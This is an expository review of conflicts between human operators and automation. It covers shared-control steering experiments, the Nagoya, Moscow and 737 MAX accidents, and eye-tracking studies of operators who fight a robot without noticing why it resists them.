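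Both adaptive versions produced smaller conflict torques than the stiff assistant. In wide bends, drivers spent 30% of the time in conflict with the stiff assistant and about 11% with the others. Safety margins, which Zwaan and colleagues judged by the lowest tenth of the times to lane crossing, hardly differed among the four assistants. Even the stiff one did not reliably keep the car further from the lines. Zwaan suspects this was because the automation's path cut corners more sharply than the drivers did, so following it closely added no margin.

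These results are good evidence for preferring adaptive authority to permanently stiff guidance. The evidence for preferring it to permanently soft guidance is weaker, because the soft assistant also caused little conflict and left similar margins. Still, drivers reversed the wheel less often on narrow roads with the adaptive versions than with the soft assistant, and the two-way version gave better margins in narrow bends. The drivers' ratings of the four assistants did not differ significantly. Their comments suggested that people who disliked the automation's path complained more as the wheel got stiffer, while people who were comfortable with the path preferred a stiff wheel.

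The asymmetric version showed no measurable benefit over the two-way one. In practice the two differed in stiffness by only about 10%, so the experiment was a poor test of the idea.

None of these drivers had a reason to leave the lane, but a driver steering round a deep hole would, and that manoeuvre itself reduces the time to lane crossing. Both versions would stiffen the steering as the car approached the line, and the asymmetric one would specifically resist steering in the direction the driver needed to go. Zwaan anticipated something like this and kept the stiffness from rising further at the line, because drivers may have reasons for leaving the lane that the system does not account for. The driver could still overpower the assistant, but would have to push hardest when they most needed to cross the line.

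### Showing the driver what comes next

Drivers can feel from the force on the wheel what the automation is doing now, but they can learn little from it about what the automation will do in five seconds. If timing conflicts arise because drivers don't know the automation's plan, displaying the plan should reduce those conflicts.

Labrujere tested this with 24 drivers on a simulated two-lane road, who travelled at 100 km/h and overtook cars travelling at 80. The automation started to move out 12.5 seconds before the car would have hit the one in front in half of the manoeuvres, and 4.7 seconds before in the rest. Each person drove once with no display, once with the automation's path drawn on the road, and once with the path plus lines marking the last safe moment to move out and the first safe moment to return.

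Without a display, 63% of the torque difference in late overtakes built up before the automation began to move out. In early overtakes, about half built up between when it moved out and when the two cars were side by side. These intervals were not equally long, but the pattern fits drivers trying to leave the lane in late overtakes and holding back in early ones.

The displays did not significantly reduce the torque difference or the distance between the driver's path and the automation's. They did improve acceptance. On a scale from −2 to +2, average satisfaction with early overtakes rose from 0.24 without a display to 0.78 with the fuller one. For late overtakes it rose from −0.82 to −0.38, so drivers still disliked them. The displays' overall effect on acceptance was significant, though no single pair of conditions differed significantly.

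The averages may hide changes in individual drivers. When Labrujere sorted the drivers by what they did in early overtakes, 10 of the 24 followed the automation's path without a display, 18 did so when they could see the path, and 11 when they could also see the safe limits. This was a later, exploratory analysis, but seeing only the path may have encouraged drivers to follow it, while seeing the limits may have shown them other safe options. Labrujere reports that an earlier display of both the path and the limits, for stationary obstacles, did reduce conflicts.

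A display can settle a conflict only if the driver is willing to adopt the automation's plan once they know it. Some drivers in Labrujere's study kept to their own timing under all three conditions but still preferred having a display. Knowing what the automation was about to do evidently made the disagreement more acceptable to them.

### When each side chooses a different way round

*Quantifying the performance of an adaptive haptic shared control paradigm* (Izadi and Ghasemi, 2022) describes an experiment that created a conflict much like the one in the two-spring example. Twenty-seven people drove a simulated vehicle at 13 metres per second along a road with ten obstacles, each of which appeared when it was 40 metres away, or about three seconds ahead. An arrow on the screen showed the driver which side to take, and a message asked for a tight or a loose grip. At six of the ten obstacles,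 the automation's path went round the opposite side.

*Towards Explainable Robots*, Izadi's doctoral dissertation (2022), gives the full results of the experiment, in which the automation could adjust its stiffness as the driver could. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2019), the automation's stiffness was fixed, so only the driver could adjust how firmly they held the wheel. The later experiment tested three versions of the automation, including an "assistive" one that gave most weight to the driver's intended steering and so resisted little, and an "active-safety" one that gave most weight to its own and resisted strongly.

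The adaptive version measured how hard the driver gripped the wheel. It softened when the grip was tight, which it took as a sign that the driver meant to keep control, and stiffened to take over when the grip was loose. This stops the escalation in the two-spring model, because the automation gives way as the driver stiffens.

| Version | Obstacles hit, same side | Obstacles hit, opposite sides | Average clearance, opposite sides (tight grip / loose grip) |
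|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | 7 of 216 | 5 of 324 | 1.10 m / 1.02 m |
| Adaptive | 0 of 216 | 6 of 324 | 1.52 m / 1.43 m |
| Active-safety | 6 of 216 | 9 of 324 | 0.47 m / 0.42 m |

The clearance is the greatest sideways distance between the vehicle and a safety boundary around the obstacle. When driver and automation chose the same side, it was about 1.5 metres with all three versions. When they chose opposite sides, it shrank by about a third with the assistive version and by about two thirds with the active-safety one, as the two springs suggest, because stiffer automation pulls the vehicle closer to the middle. The adaptive version preserved nearly all of the clearance.

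The clearances support Izadi's conclusion that the adaptive version was best at resolving conflicts while keeping the vehicle safe, but the collision counts are less convincing. The adaptive version had fewer collisions than the assistive one only at obstacles where driver and automation agreed. Where they disagreed, it had six, against five for the assistive version and nine for the active-safety one, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. Izadi also gives the adaptive version's total as four, although the separate figures add up to six.

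Five of those six collisions happened when drivers were holding the wheel loosely, as instructed on the screen. Under the adaptive rule, a loose grip causes the automation to take over, so it stiffened and pulled towards the other side. Outside the laboratory, people may hold a wheel loosely because they are relaxed, tired or confident, and still know where they want to go. Five collisions are too few to prove that the rule caused them, but they are the kind of accident the rule could be expected to produce.

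The torques also fit this explanation. Drivers and automation pushed against each other harder when they had chosen opposite sides, and hardest with the active-safety version. With the adaptive version, the peak torque in these conflicts was almost the same whether the driver's grip was tight or loose, as expected if the automation became less stiff when the driver stiffened, and vice versa.

The software also had the driver's choice in advance, because it estimated where the driver wanted to steer from a path round the side that the arrow had assigned. A real car would have to infer that choice within about three seconds, which is difficult. The drivers had no reason of their own to prefer left or right, so they may have given up more readily than someone who had seen a child on one side of the road.

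### Treating the conflict itself as a signal

*Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles* (2025) proposes a rule for sharing control without a grip sensor. The software multiplies the driver's steering input by the automation's and adds up the products over a short interval. If both steer the same way, the total is positive and the automation gets more control, which relieves the driver. If they steer in opposite directions, the total is negative and the driver gets most of the control.

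The design mixes the two steering commands in software, which Wang, Na and colleagues (2020) call indirect shared control in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*. The same rule could also set the stiffness of a motorised wheel.

If the driver steered towards the lane line to avoid the hole in the road, the rule based on time to lane crossing would stiffen the wheel, while the 2025 rule would detect opposing inputs and yield. The 2025 rule is better for a driver with a good reason to leave the lane. But neither rule measures whether the driver or the automation is right, so the 2025 rule would also give the larger share of control to a driver about to move into the path of an unseen car, just as the automation was steering to prevent a crash.

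George and colleagues examined a case in which the driver was right. Twenty-four people overtook cars and motorcycles in a simulator while the automation followed a path recorded in advance. In every run with automation, following this path would have taken the car into the side of a motorcycle without warning unless the driver intervened. The drivers used both haptic shared control and a version of traded control, then rated how the car had seemed to them.

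The more conflict torque in a run, the less drivers felt that the car had understood their intentions. Their sense of understanding the car, and of working together with it, did not fall significantly. This automation could not adapt to anyone, so it had no way of understanding their intentions. George and colleagues infer that careful tuning of the forces may be enough to make drivers feel understood. That is useful for comfort, but it also makes a driver's sense of being understood poor evidence that a system has registered what they are trying to do.

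In an exploratory analysis of the haptic runs, drivers felt more in control when there was more conflict torque. George and colleagues did not correct this analysis for the large number of comparisons, so it may be a chance result. If it holds up, one explanation is that drivers get direct proof of their influence only when they push against the automation and see the car respond.

A designer can remove that influence entirely. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) describes a system that teaches advanced driving through forces on the wheel. At the highest level of assistance, it adds a torque that ideally cancels the driver's own, giving the automation full authority. The cancelling torque fades as the level falls from 100 to 60, and by the end of the process the learner has full control of the steering. This makes sense for a learner who is meant to feel an expert's line round a track. In an ordinary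 car, the same counter-torque would stop a driver from steering round the hole, because the automation would match every increase in force.

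## Aircraft automation that pushes back when pilots correct it

On some airliners, the pilot and the automation can work against each other by moving different surfaces on the tail. The aircraft may fly almost normally even as each works harder to counter the other. If the pilot then switches the automation off, the surface it was moving stays where it is, and the aircraft is badly out of balance. A driver struggling against a motorised steering wheel, by contrast, ends the conflict at once by no longer pushing.

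### Two surfaces that control the pitch

An aircraft's pitch is how far its nose points above or below the horizon. Pilots control it mainly by pushing or pulling the control column, which moves the elevator, a surface hinged to the rear edge of the horizontal stabiliser. The stabiliser looks like a small wing on the tail, and the whole of it can also tilt, slowly but with a large effect on pitch. Pilots and autopilots tilt it to trim the aircraft, so that it holds a steady pitch without constant force on the column.

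On the Airbus A300-600, the stabiliser and elevator together have about three times the area of the elevator alone, according to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), Japan's official account of a crash at Nagoya. Moving the stabiliser one degree therefore changes the pitch much more than moving the elevator one degree.

Suppose, for illustration, that one degree of stabiliser has the effect of two degrees of elevator, and that the elevator can move 15 degrees each way. The autopilot is set to climb, but the pilot wants to stay level. When the autopilot tilts the stabiliser one degree nose-up, the pilot cancels the effect with two degrees of elevator. The aircraft still isn't climbing, so the autopilot tilts the stabiliser another degree. After seven degrees, the pilot needs 14 of the elevator's 15 degrees just to stay level.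 If the engines, which are mounted under the wings, then speed up, they will push the nose up, and the pilot will have only one degree of elevator left to stop it.

Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, call this reserve the capacity for manoeuvre. For a surface that has moved by u and can move by at most umax, it is:

capacity = 1 − |u| / umax

In the example, the capacity falls from 1 to about 0.07 while the aircraft flies level. Eraslan and colleagues propose that pilots monitor this figure and step in when it runs low. In simulations with an airline pilot and several students, this improved both flying accuracy and remaining capacity. The simulations tested control surfaces that had lost some of their effect, not fights with an autopilot, but the same figure would show a pilot how much capacity a fight was using up.

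An autopilot's mode determines the path it follows. Land mode guides the aircraft down to the runway. Go-around mode adds thrust and makes the aircraft climb when pilots abandon a landing. On the A300-600, pilots select go-around mode with levers just below the thrust lever knobs, where their fingers can trigger them by accident.

In most modes, the A300's autopilot disconnected if a pilot pushed or pulled the column with more than 15 kilograms of force. *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a review of the Nagoya crash by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains that in land and go-around modes the autopilot stayed connected however hard the pilot pushed. The pilot could still move the elevator, which Airbus called an override and meant as protection against a faulty autopilot. But the autopilot kept control of the stabiliser and responded to the pilot's input by tilting it to bring the aircraft back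 to the programmed path.

### Moscow, 1991

On 11 February 1991, an Airbus A310 of the East German airline Interflug was approaching Moscow on autopilot, with 109 people on board, when air traffic control told the crew to go around. According to the FAA, the crew set a level-off altitude of 2,260 feet (about 690 metres) and selected go-around mode at about 1,275 feet.

The crew wanted to climb and the autopilot was set to climb, but it raised the nose further than the pilot wanted, so the pilot pushed the column forward. In go-around mode, this did not disconnect the autopilot. The autopilot tilted the stabiliser 12 degrees nose-up while the pilot held the elevator 14 degrees nose-down. The pilot still had influence through the elevator, which was holding the nose down, but had not overridden the autopilot. In a letter to the regulator, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1994)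 wrote that the crew apparently did not realise they were resisting the autopilot.

As the aircraft climbed through 1,500 feet, the autopilot changed to the mode for levelling off, in which a push on the column would disconnect it. The pilot was still pushing, so the autopilot finally disconnected, but this left the crew with high thrust and a stabiliser tilted far nose-up. The nose rose until it pointed almost straight up, the speed fell to 30 knots and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It dropped to about 1,400 feet and then climbed steeply again. The FAA counts four of these cycles, the last of which reached 11,755 feet, while the NTSB counts three severe pitch-ups.

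According to the FAA, the crew believed during these cycles that the autopilot was still on and that they were fighting it, although it had disconnected. They hadn't noticed earlier, when they were actually fighting it. Pressing the disconnect button at the start would have stopped the stabiliser before it moved far. Once the autopilot was off, the crew needed to trim the nose down. They regained control at about 8,700 feet, after reducing thrust in a dive and then accidentally activating the electric trim. Nobody was injured.

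### Nagoya, 1994

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines flight 140, an A300-600R from Taipei, was landing at Nagoya by hand while the captain supervised. At about 1,070 feet, the first officer accidentally triggered a go-around lever. The table gives the timeline that the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reconstructed from the flight recorders.

| Seconds before impact | What happened | What the crew had lost |
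|---|---|---|
| 100 | The first officer triggers the lever. Thrust increases and the aircraft levels off. The captain notices within seconds and says to disengage it | Nothing yet, because the autopilots are off and both pilots know about the lever |
| 87 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots, which start in go-around mode | Override by force: pushing the column will not disconnect the autopilots |
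| 85 to 68 | The first officer keeps pushing the nose down. The autopilots tilt the stabiliser from 5.3° to 12.3° nose-up, close to its limit | Understanding: neither pilot seems to notice that the stabiliser is moving |
| 56 | The first officer disconnects the autopilots, but the stabiliser stays at 12.3° | Much of the elevator's influence, although the override has now worked |
| 48 | The aircraft has slowed, and an automatic protection against stalling adds thrust, which raises the nose | Most of the remaining influence |
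| 42 | The captain takes over and pushes the column fully forward, but the aircraft begins to climb | The ability to lower the nose with the column |
| 34 | The captain abandons the landing and adds thrust again | The same, and more thrust raises the nose further |
| 19 | The nose reaches about 53° above the horizon and the aircraft has stalled | Effective control of the aircraft |

The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board, according to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission.

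The pilots knew they were in go-around mode, and the captain pointed it out to the first officer twice more after first noticing the lever. But they did not know how to leave it. To cancel the mode, they had to select another mode for the vertical path and another for the direction, and pressing the land-mode button did neither. The commission thinks the crew probably pressed only that button. The operating manual was also misleading, because it described a step after which the words "GO AROUND" disappeared from the display even though part of the mode was still active.

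The pilots knew which mode was engaged, but they could not tell from this what it was doing to the tail. The first officer pressed the electric trim switch three times, apparently to relieve the heavy force on the column, but the switch did not work while the autopilots were on. After disconnecting them, he reported, "Sir, I still cannot push it down." The captain may not have realised that the autopilots had been on, or he may have believed from his experience of flying Boeing 747s that a pilot could safely overpower them.

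Before the stabiliser had moved far, it would have been enough for the crew to disconnect the autopilots and fly by hand. The FAA notes that turning the trim wheel beside the pilots' seats would also have disconnected the automatic trim. In the last minute, the crew needed to trim the nose down continuously for several seconds. The captain pressed the trim switch only intermittently, and the stabiliser moved back just 1.4 degrees in eight seconds. The commission concluded that he did not know how far out of trim the aircraft was.

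The stall protection made the problem worse. It added thrust because the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, which is a sensible response when an aircraft is in trim. With the stabiliser tilted so far, the added thrust helped raise the nose another 9.5 degrees. Both automatic functions worked as designed, but their combined effect worked against the pilots, who had already switched off the first when the second activated.

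### Earlier incidents and a postponed repair

The commission describes three earlier conflicts of this kind in Airbus aircraft. In March 1985, the crew of an A300 pushed the column to continue a descent after the autopilot had begun to hold an altitude, and the stabiliser moved to its nose-up limit. At Helsinki in January 1989, a captain accidentally triggered the go-around levers, as the first officer later did at Nagoya. The nose rose to more than 35 degrees and the speed fell to 94 knots before the captain recovered by turning the trim wheel by hand. The third incident happened at Moscow.

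After the 1985 incident, Airbus developed a modification that disconnected the autopilot when a pilot applied 15 kilograms of force, but it did not work in go-around mode or during the last part of a landing. Airbus did not offer a version that also worked in go-around mode above 400 feet until June 1993, after the Helsinki and Moscow incidents. The Nagoya aircraft was well above 400 feet when its stabiliser moved, and the commission believes the new version would have prevented the imbalance.

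Airbus had classed this modification as "recommended" rather than "mandatory". China Airlines decided to install it whenever an aircraft's flight control computer needed repair, but it sent none of these computers for repair in the ten months before the crash. The commission found that Airbus had not clearly explained the technical background of the earlier incidents, which made it harder for airlines to judge how urgent the modification was.

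The A300-600 had also lost a warning during its development. Its original design sounded a tone, called the whooler, whenever the stabiliser kept moving, whether a pilot or the autopilot was moving it. After British regulators complained that it sounded too much during automatic landings, Airbus removed it from all flight under autopilot command. The pilots at Nagoya could still have looked at a trim indicator or watched the trim wheels turn, but these were low between their seats in a dark cockpit, and both pilots were trying to land.

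Other manufacturers gave pilots more ways to end such a fight. The NTSB reported in its letter about Nagoya that autopilots on Boeing and Douglas airliners could disconnect when a pilot pushed the column or pressed the trim switch. Some of these airliners also had switches that cut off electric trim if the pilot moved the column in the opposite direction. Twenty-four years later, a Boeing system that bypassed these cutoff switches contributed to another crash.

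### The 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, was software that Boeing added to the 737 MAX to make it handle like the previous generation of 737s. It worked only when pilots were flying by hand and had retracted the flaps, the panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing. If the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, became high, MCAS adjusted the stabiliser to push the nose down.

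On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped the electric motor from trimming the nose down. Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that Boeing disabled this protection whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to act while the pilot was pulling back. Pulling back could therefore stop one kind of runaway trim but not the kind caused by MCAS. The pilots' other ways of stopping the trim also differed in what they stopped and for how long.

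| Pilot's action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Pull the column back | Raises the nose with the elevator, but MCAS keeps moving the stabiliser |
| Hold the thumb switch for nose-up trim | Stops MCAS and moves the stabiliser back, but MCAS can start again |
| Extend the flaps | Keeps MCAS inactive while they are out |
| Use the cutout switches for electric trim | Stops MCAS, but leaves the pilots only a hand-operated wheel to trim with |

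In October 2018, mechanics in Bali replaced an angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The new sensor's readings were off by 21 degrees, but their installation test did not reveal the error. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim. They then flew on to Jakarta. A third pilot who happened to be travelling in the cockpit seems to have been crucial, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). After landing, the crew reported some of the faults, but not that they had switched off the electric trim.

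The aircraft took off again the next morning, 29 October, as flight 610. Indonesia's transport safety committee describes the flight in its *2018 035 PK LQP Final Report*. As the aircraft left the ground, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of an imminent stall, and it kept shaking for most of the flight. Messages also appeared that the two pilots' instruments were showing different airspeeds and altitudes. Both warnings began before MCAS had moved anything.

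About two minutes after take-off, the crew retracted the flaps, which allowed MCAS to act. It moved the trim from 6.1 to 3.8 units in ten seconds. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again, and one of the pilots trimmed the nose up for five seconds, bringing the trim back to 4.7 units. The aircraft lost about 600 feet. MCAS stayed inactive while the flaps were extended, but the crew retracted them again. Barshi and colleagues found nothing in the published cockpit transcript to explain why.

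From then on, the captain repeatedly used the thumb switch to undo what MCAS had done. Each correction returned the stabiliser to a safe position, but only until MCAS started again. He did not understand the cause, because neither the aircraft's manual nor his training had mentioned MCAS. After 21 activations, he gave the controls to the first officer without mentioning how much he had been trimming. The first officer corrected too little, so the imbalance grew with successive activations, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

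The Ethiopian Airlines crew who met the same fault on 10 March 2019 had more information, because regulators had ordered airlines after the Indonesian crash to give pilots instructions for handling unexpected stabiliser movement. A false angle-of-attack reading triggered MCAS soon after take-off from Addis Ababa. According to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*, the crew pulled back and trimmed against it but did not undo all of the nose-down movement. After MCAS had activated twice, they used the cutout switches.

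This override worked, but it also disabled the pilots' electric trim, leaving them with a hand wheel that is hard to turn when the aircraft is flying fast and badly out of trim. The Ethiopian investigators counted four automatic nose-down commands, some of which did not move the stabiliser, apparently because the crew had switched off the trim, according to Centre for Aviation's *Ethiopia Ministry of Transport releases report on Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX*. The crew eventually switched electric trim back on, MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board. To save the aircraft, the crew would probably have had to restore the trim with the thumb switch before using the cutout switches, because the cutout switches leave the stabiliser where MCAS has moved it.

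### A wrong mode and a false reading

The conflict at Nagoya began with a slip of the hand and was over goals, because the autopilots were set to climb away while the crew wanted to land. The autopilots worked from correct information, so a perfect sensor would have changed nothing. On the 737 MAX, the conflict was over facts. MCAS was set to prevent a dangerously high angle of attack, which the pilots also wanted to avoid, but it acted on a wrong sensor reading and would have stayed inactive with a correct one.

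The Moscow incident is closer to Nagoya, except that the Moscow crew had selected go-around mode deliberately and agreed with its purpose. They only wanted to climb less steeply. On a shared steering wheel, a difference like this might require a little extra effort from the driver, but here it nearly destroyed the aircraft because the autopilot kept moving the stabiliser against the pilot's push, and the movement accumulated.

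In an accident at Tahiti in September 1993, the automation and the pilot instead acted against each other on the same control. The automatic system on an Air France Boeing 747 began a go-around during the approach, and the pilot held the thrust levers back by hand to continue the landing. On touchdown, one lever slipped from his grip and moved to full thrust. The aircraft veered off the runway into a lagoon, with four minor injuries, according to the FAA. The pilot could feel this conflict throughout, unlike the stabiliser's movement at Nagoya, but he could counter the automation only while he held all four levers.

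None of these systems was fully adaptive. They reacted to the state of the aircraft by fixed rules, without assessing the pilots or revising those rules. An engineer could have predicted the stabiliser's response to a push at Nagoya as easily as the lane-keeping assistant's response to a driver who steers round a hole. The crews still struggled, which suggests that fixed rules are not enough to make automation understandable to its users.

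The autopilot that Eraslan and colleagues describe is more adaptive. It compares the aircraft's movements with those of a reference model and continually adjusts its own settings to reduce the difference. It also estimates unknown changes in the aircraft's trim and compensates for them. If a pilot pushed the column without disconnecting such an autopilot, it might adjust itself to cancel the push, as it would any other disturbance. Both arrangements that Eraslan and colleagues tested avoid this, because the pilot either takes over completely or leaves the controls to the autopilot and supplies estimates that help it adjust.

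### Crew error and design

The case for crew error at Nagoya is substantial. The manual told pilots not to change the aircraft's path with the controls while the autopilot was engaged, and warned that doing so in land or go-around mode could put the aircraft dangerously out of trim. The pilots could disconnect the autopilot with a button, but they pressed it too late. The first officer also did not report that he could not change the mode or that the column was unusually heavy, and the captain did not check whether the first officer had carried out his instructions.

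The FAA describes the Japanese investigation as focused mainly on crew error, and the findings partly support that description. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission lists 12 causes, seven of which concern what the crew did or failed to understand. But for two of these seven, the commission also blames the position of the go-around lever or the unclear manual. Three more causes concern the aircraft's behaviour or its lack of a warning, and the last two concern the modification that Airbus had not made mandatory and China Airlines had not installed.

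The strongest evidence that crew error does not fully explain the accident is that other crews had done much the same thing. In 1985, 1989 and 1991, pilots pushed against the autopilot without realising in time what the stabiliser was doing. Designers should expect a mistake that recurs among crews of different airlines, even if those crews' training and habits were imperfect. Airbus had assumed that pilots would not keep pushing while the autopilot was engaged, but by 1994 pilots had done so in three incidents.

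The records don't show that training had corrected the mistake. A checklist from the first officer's 1992 simulator course included misuse of the autopilot in go-around mode, and the instructor had marked the item as complete, but investigators could not find out how the first officer had practised it. The captain had trained in a simulator in Thailand that reportedly did not reproduce the autopilot's behaviour in that mode.

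Investigators had the same argument after the Ethiopian crash. Ethiopia's final report, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, attributed the crash to repeated MCAS commands triggered by the false reading. The NTSB (2023) objected that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. French investigators suggested that the airline had done little more than send its pilots the new instructions, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

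These criticisms of the airline may well be right, but they don't weaken the case against the design. The Lion Air crew who reached Jakarta stopped MCAS without having heard of it, but they had an extra pilot to help them. The Ethiopian crew used the switches they had been told to use and still could not recover. A safety system that depends on pilots responding quickly and in the right order gives ordinary crews little margin, especially when other alarms are sounding and stress narrows their attention, as Barshi and colleagues emphasize. The Indonesian investigators also judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate.

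### What Airbus, Boeing and the regulators changed

In August 1994, the French regulator ordered airlines to install the Airbus modification within 24 months. The modification makes the autopilot disconnect in go-around mode if the pilot applies more than 15 kilograms of force above 400 feet. The FAA gave US operators 60 days from November to install it. China Airlines had completed the work by 7 September.

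The modification therefore left a gap close to the ground. Airbus argued that below 400 feet pilots should need only slight pressure to refine the approach. The NTSB replied that the stabiliser could still reach its limit before landing, and recommended that enough force from the pilot should disconnect the autopilot at any altitude and in any mode. The Japanese commission was similarly worried about pilots who try to hold the nose down during a go-around that starts very low. Both wanted a better warning when the stabiliser moves. Their objections are sound, because the modification prevents what happened at Nagoya but leaves the same mechanism in place below 400 feet, where a crew has even less time to recover.

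Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide for 20 months, according to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report*. Before it returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS in three main ways. The software now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they disagree significantly. It acts only once each time the angle becomes high, so pilots no longer have to keep undoing it. It can also never move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract with the column alone.

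Comparing the sensors addresses the specific fault that caused both crashes. The trim limit is more general because it protects pilots even if MCAS acts wrongly for an unforeseen reason. It also restricts how far out of trim the aircraft can be after any fight between pilot and automation, which the Airbus change does not do, because disconnecting the autopilot leaves the stabiliser where it was.

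After the first MAX crash, pilots received written instructions but no formal training on MCAS. Regulators later required simulator training before pilots could fly the redesigned aircraft. Nagoya and other accidents also led the FAA and the industry to revise how pilots learn to recover from a stall. Earlier training emphasised adding thrust and losing as little height as possible. Pilots now learn to disconnect the autopilot and automatic thrust first, then lower the nose, using nose-down trim if needed. They add thrust only as necessary, because it can push the nose back up on aircraft like the A300.

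## How a conflict narrows attention and hides the reason for it

An indicator between the pilots' seats at Nagoya showed that the stabiliser was moving, but neither pilot seems to have noticed. This may be partly because fighting with automation makes people less likely to see the information they need to end the fight.

Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, describe such a conflict as a vicious circle. When the automation does something unexpected, the user tries to take back control, works harder at the original goal, and concentrates on the one display that seems useful for it. The user then misses a message elsewhere that explains the automation's action. Without that explanation, the automation's next action is just as unexpected, so the conflict continues.

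Psychologists call this narrowing of attention "attentional tunnelling". They use "perseveration" to mean continuing with an action or goal after the situation has made it inappropriate. The two often occur together, but people can also watch one display closely because their task requires it, or persevere knowing all the facts. Tessier and Dehais cite French accident investigators who blamed tunnelling for more than 40% of deaths in light aircraft crashes. That figure covers crashes in general, so it doesn't show how often a conflict with automation starts the tunnelling.

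### The robot that kept going home

*Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012) tested the idea with a real ground robot. Thirteen staff of a French aerospace institute, who had all operated robots before, took turns controlling it from a closed room, using video from its camera. In a mission of about four minutes, the robot drove itself to a search area and looked for a target, a metal object with a short message on each side. When the robot came close to the target, the operator took over with a joystick to bring the camera within 1.5 metres and read both messages.

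During this last task, an experimenter triggered a low-battery event, which made the robot head back to base by the shortest route. Operators could override this by driving with the joystick, but the robot started back to base again whenever they let go.

Three things changed on the operator's screen. The battery icon turned orange above the words "Low battery". The mode label flashed twice as it changed to "Supervised", which meant the robot was driving itself. The mission panel changed to "Back to base". The operators had practised this event once before the mission and had learned that the correct response was to let the robot return to base immediately.

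Nine of the 13 participants kept trying to read the target. They said afterwards that the robot's behaviour had surprised them, but that they had not noticed the low battery or the other changes on the screen, although they had 50 seconds to do so. The other four quickly noticed the problem and let the robot go.

| During the conflict | Nine who persisted | Four who let the robot go |
|---|---|---|
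| Average heart rate above resting level | 16.77 beats per minute | 3.21 beats per minute |
| Share of viewing time spent on the video | 95.43% | 82.10% |
| Average number of areas looked at, out of nine | 3.11 | 7.75 |
| Looked at the battery indicator | None | All four |

Dehais and colleagues conclude that the conflict stressed the nine participants and that the stress narrowed their attention. They argue that a harder visual task can't explain the extra narrowing, because reading the target demanded no more of central vision after the battery event than before it.

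### Whether the conflict came first

Every operator experienced the battery event, so no comparison run shows how they would have changed over another 50 seconds of ordinary driving. The nine were already spending a larger share of their time on the video with each stage of the mission, and their heart rate had been rising since before the event. Some of the later change may have continued these trends.

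From early in the mission, the four who noticed the battery had looked at more areas of the screen and spent less time on the video than the other nine, and their heart rates had been lower during the search. Narrow attention may therefore have caused the nine to miss the message and so fight the robot, rather than resulting from the fight. Dehais and colleagues recognise that such differences might predict who will persevere.

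The sharp difference between the two groups after the event seems to favour the proposed mechanism, but the table partly compares people who were still doing a demanding task with people who had finished it. The four had stopped driving by then, so they had time to look around the screen, and their heart rate could be expected to fall.

Tessier and Dehais later combined eye movements and heart rate into a tunnelling score and published the results for two operators, only one of whom ever understood the conflict. Both operators' scores rose from low to high while they were steering by hand, before the battery event. The score of the operator who understood stayed high until the conflict ended, then returned to low within about ten seconds. These are only two examples, but they suggest that steering narrowed attention first and the conflict kept it narrow by giving the operator more steering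 to do.

The experiment is good evidence that trained people can fight a machine for most of a minute without discovering why it is resisting them. The evidence that the conflict caused their narrow focus is weak, and 13 participants are too few to estimate precisely what proportion of people would persist.

Some operators also looked at the warnings without understanding them. *Authority sharing in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) lists eye-tracking results for 14 people in the same scenario. Ten never understood the conflict, although seven of them had looked at one or more of the three changes on the screen, and one had looked at the battery. All four who did understand had looked at the battery and at least one other sign, and their conflicts lasted between 6 and 35 seconds. The conflict also ended, after 29 seconds, for one operator who never understood it. The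 two papers may describe many of the same people, so they shouldn't count as independent experiments.

### Noticing a surprise and explaining it

The robot's return to base was an automation surprise, an event in which automation does something its user did not expect and cannot at once explain. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, studied such events among airline pilots. They found that the risk is greatest when three conditions coincide:

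- the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction from its user
- the user's understanding of how it works has gaps
- the automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next

Woods and Sarter use the term "observability" for how easily a busy person can extract meaning from data, as opposed to whether the data is merely available. The labels that show the autopilot's mode on a pilot's main display have low observability, and one pilot told them that changes can always sneak in unless you stare at the display. The robot's "Supervised" label had the same weakness. It correctly showed that the robot was driving itself, but operators had to connect it with the battery icon to learn why.

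This account doesn't depend on stress, because even a calm operator who has to keep retaking the controls has less time to interpret three small changes on a screen. Woods and Sarter point out that when a situation gets worse, people have more to monitor and work out, so any extra effort the automation requires comes when they are least able to give it.

Woods and Sarter report that crews usually discover a surprise from the aircraft's behaviour, for example when it flies through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then there may be little time to recover. De Boer and Dekker, in *Models of Automation Surprise*, surveyed 200 airline pilots about their most recent surprise. Of the 176 who said how it was discovered, 89% had noticed it themselves and 7% had been warned by an alerting system. This fits what Woods and Sarter found, although some of the 89% may have noticed a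 change on a display rather than in the aircraft's behaviour.

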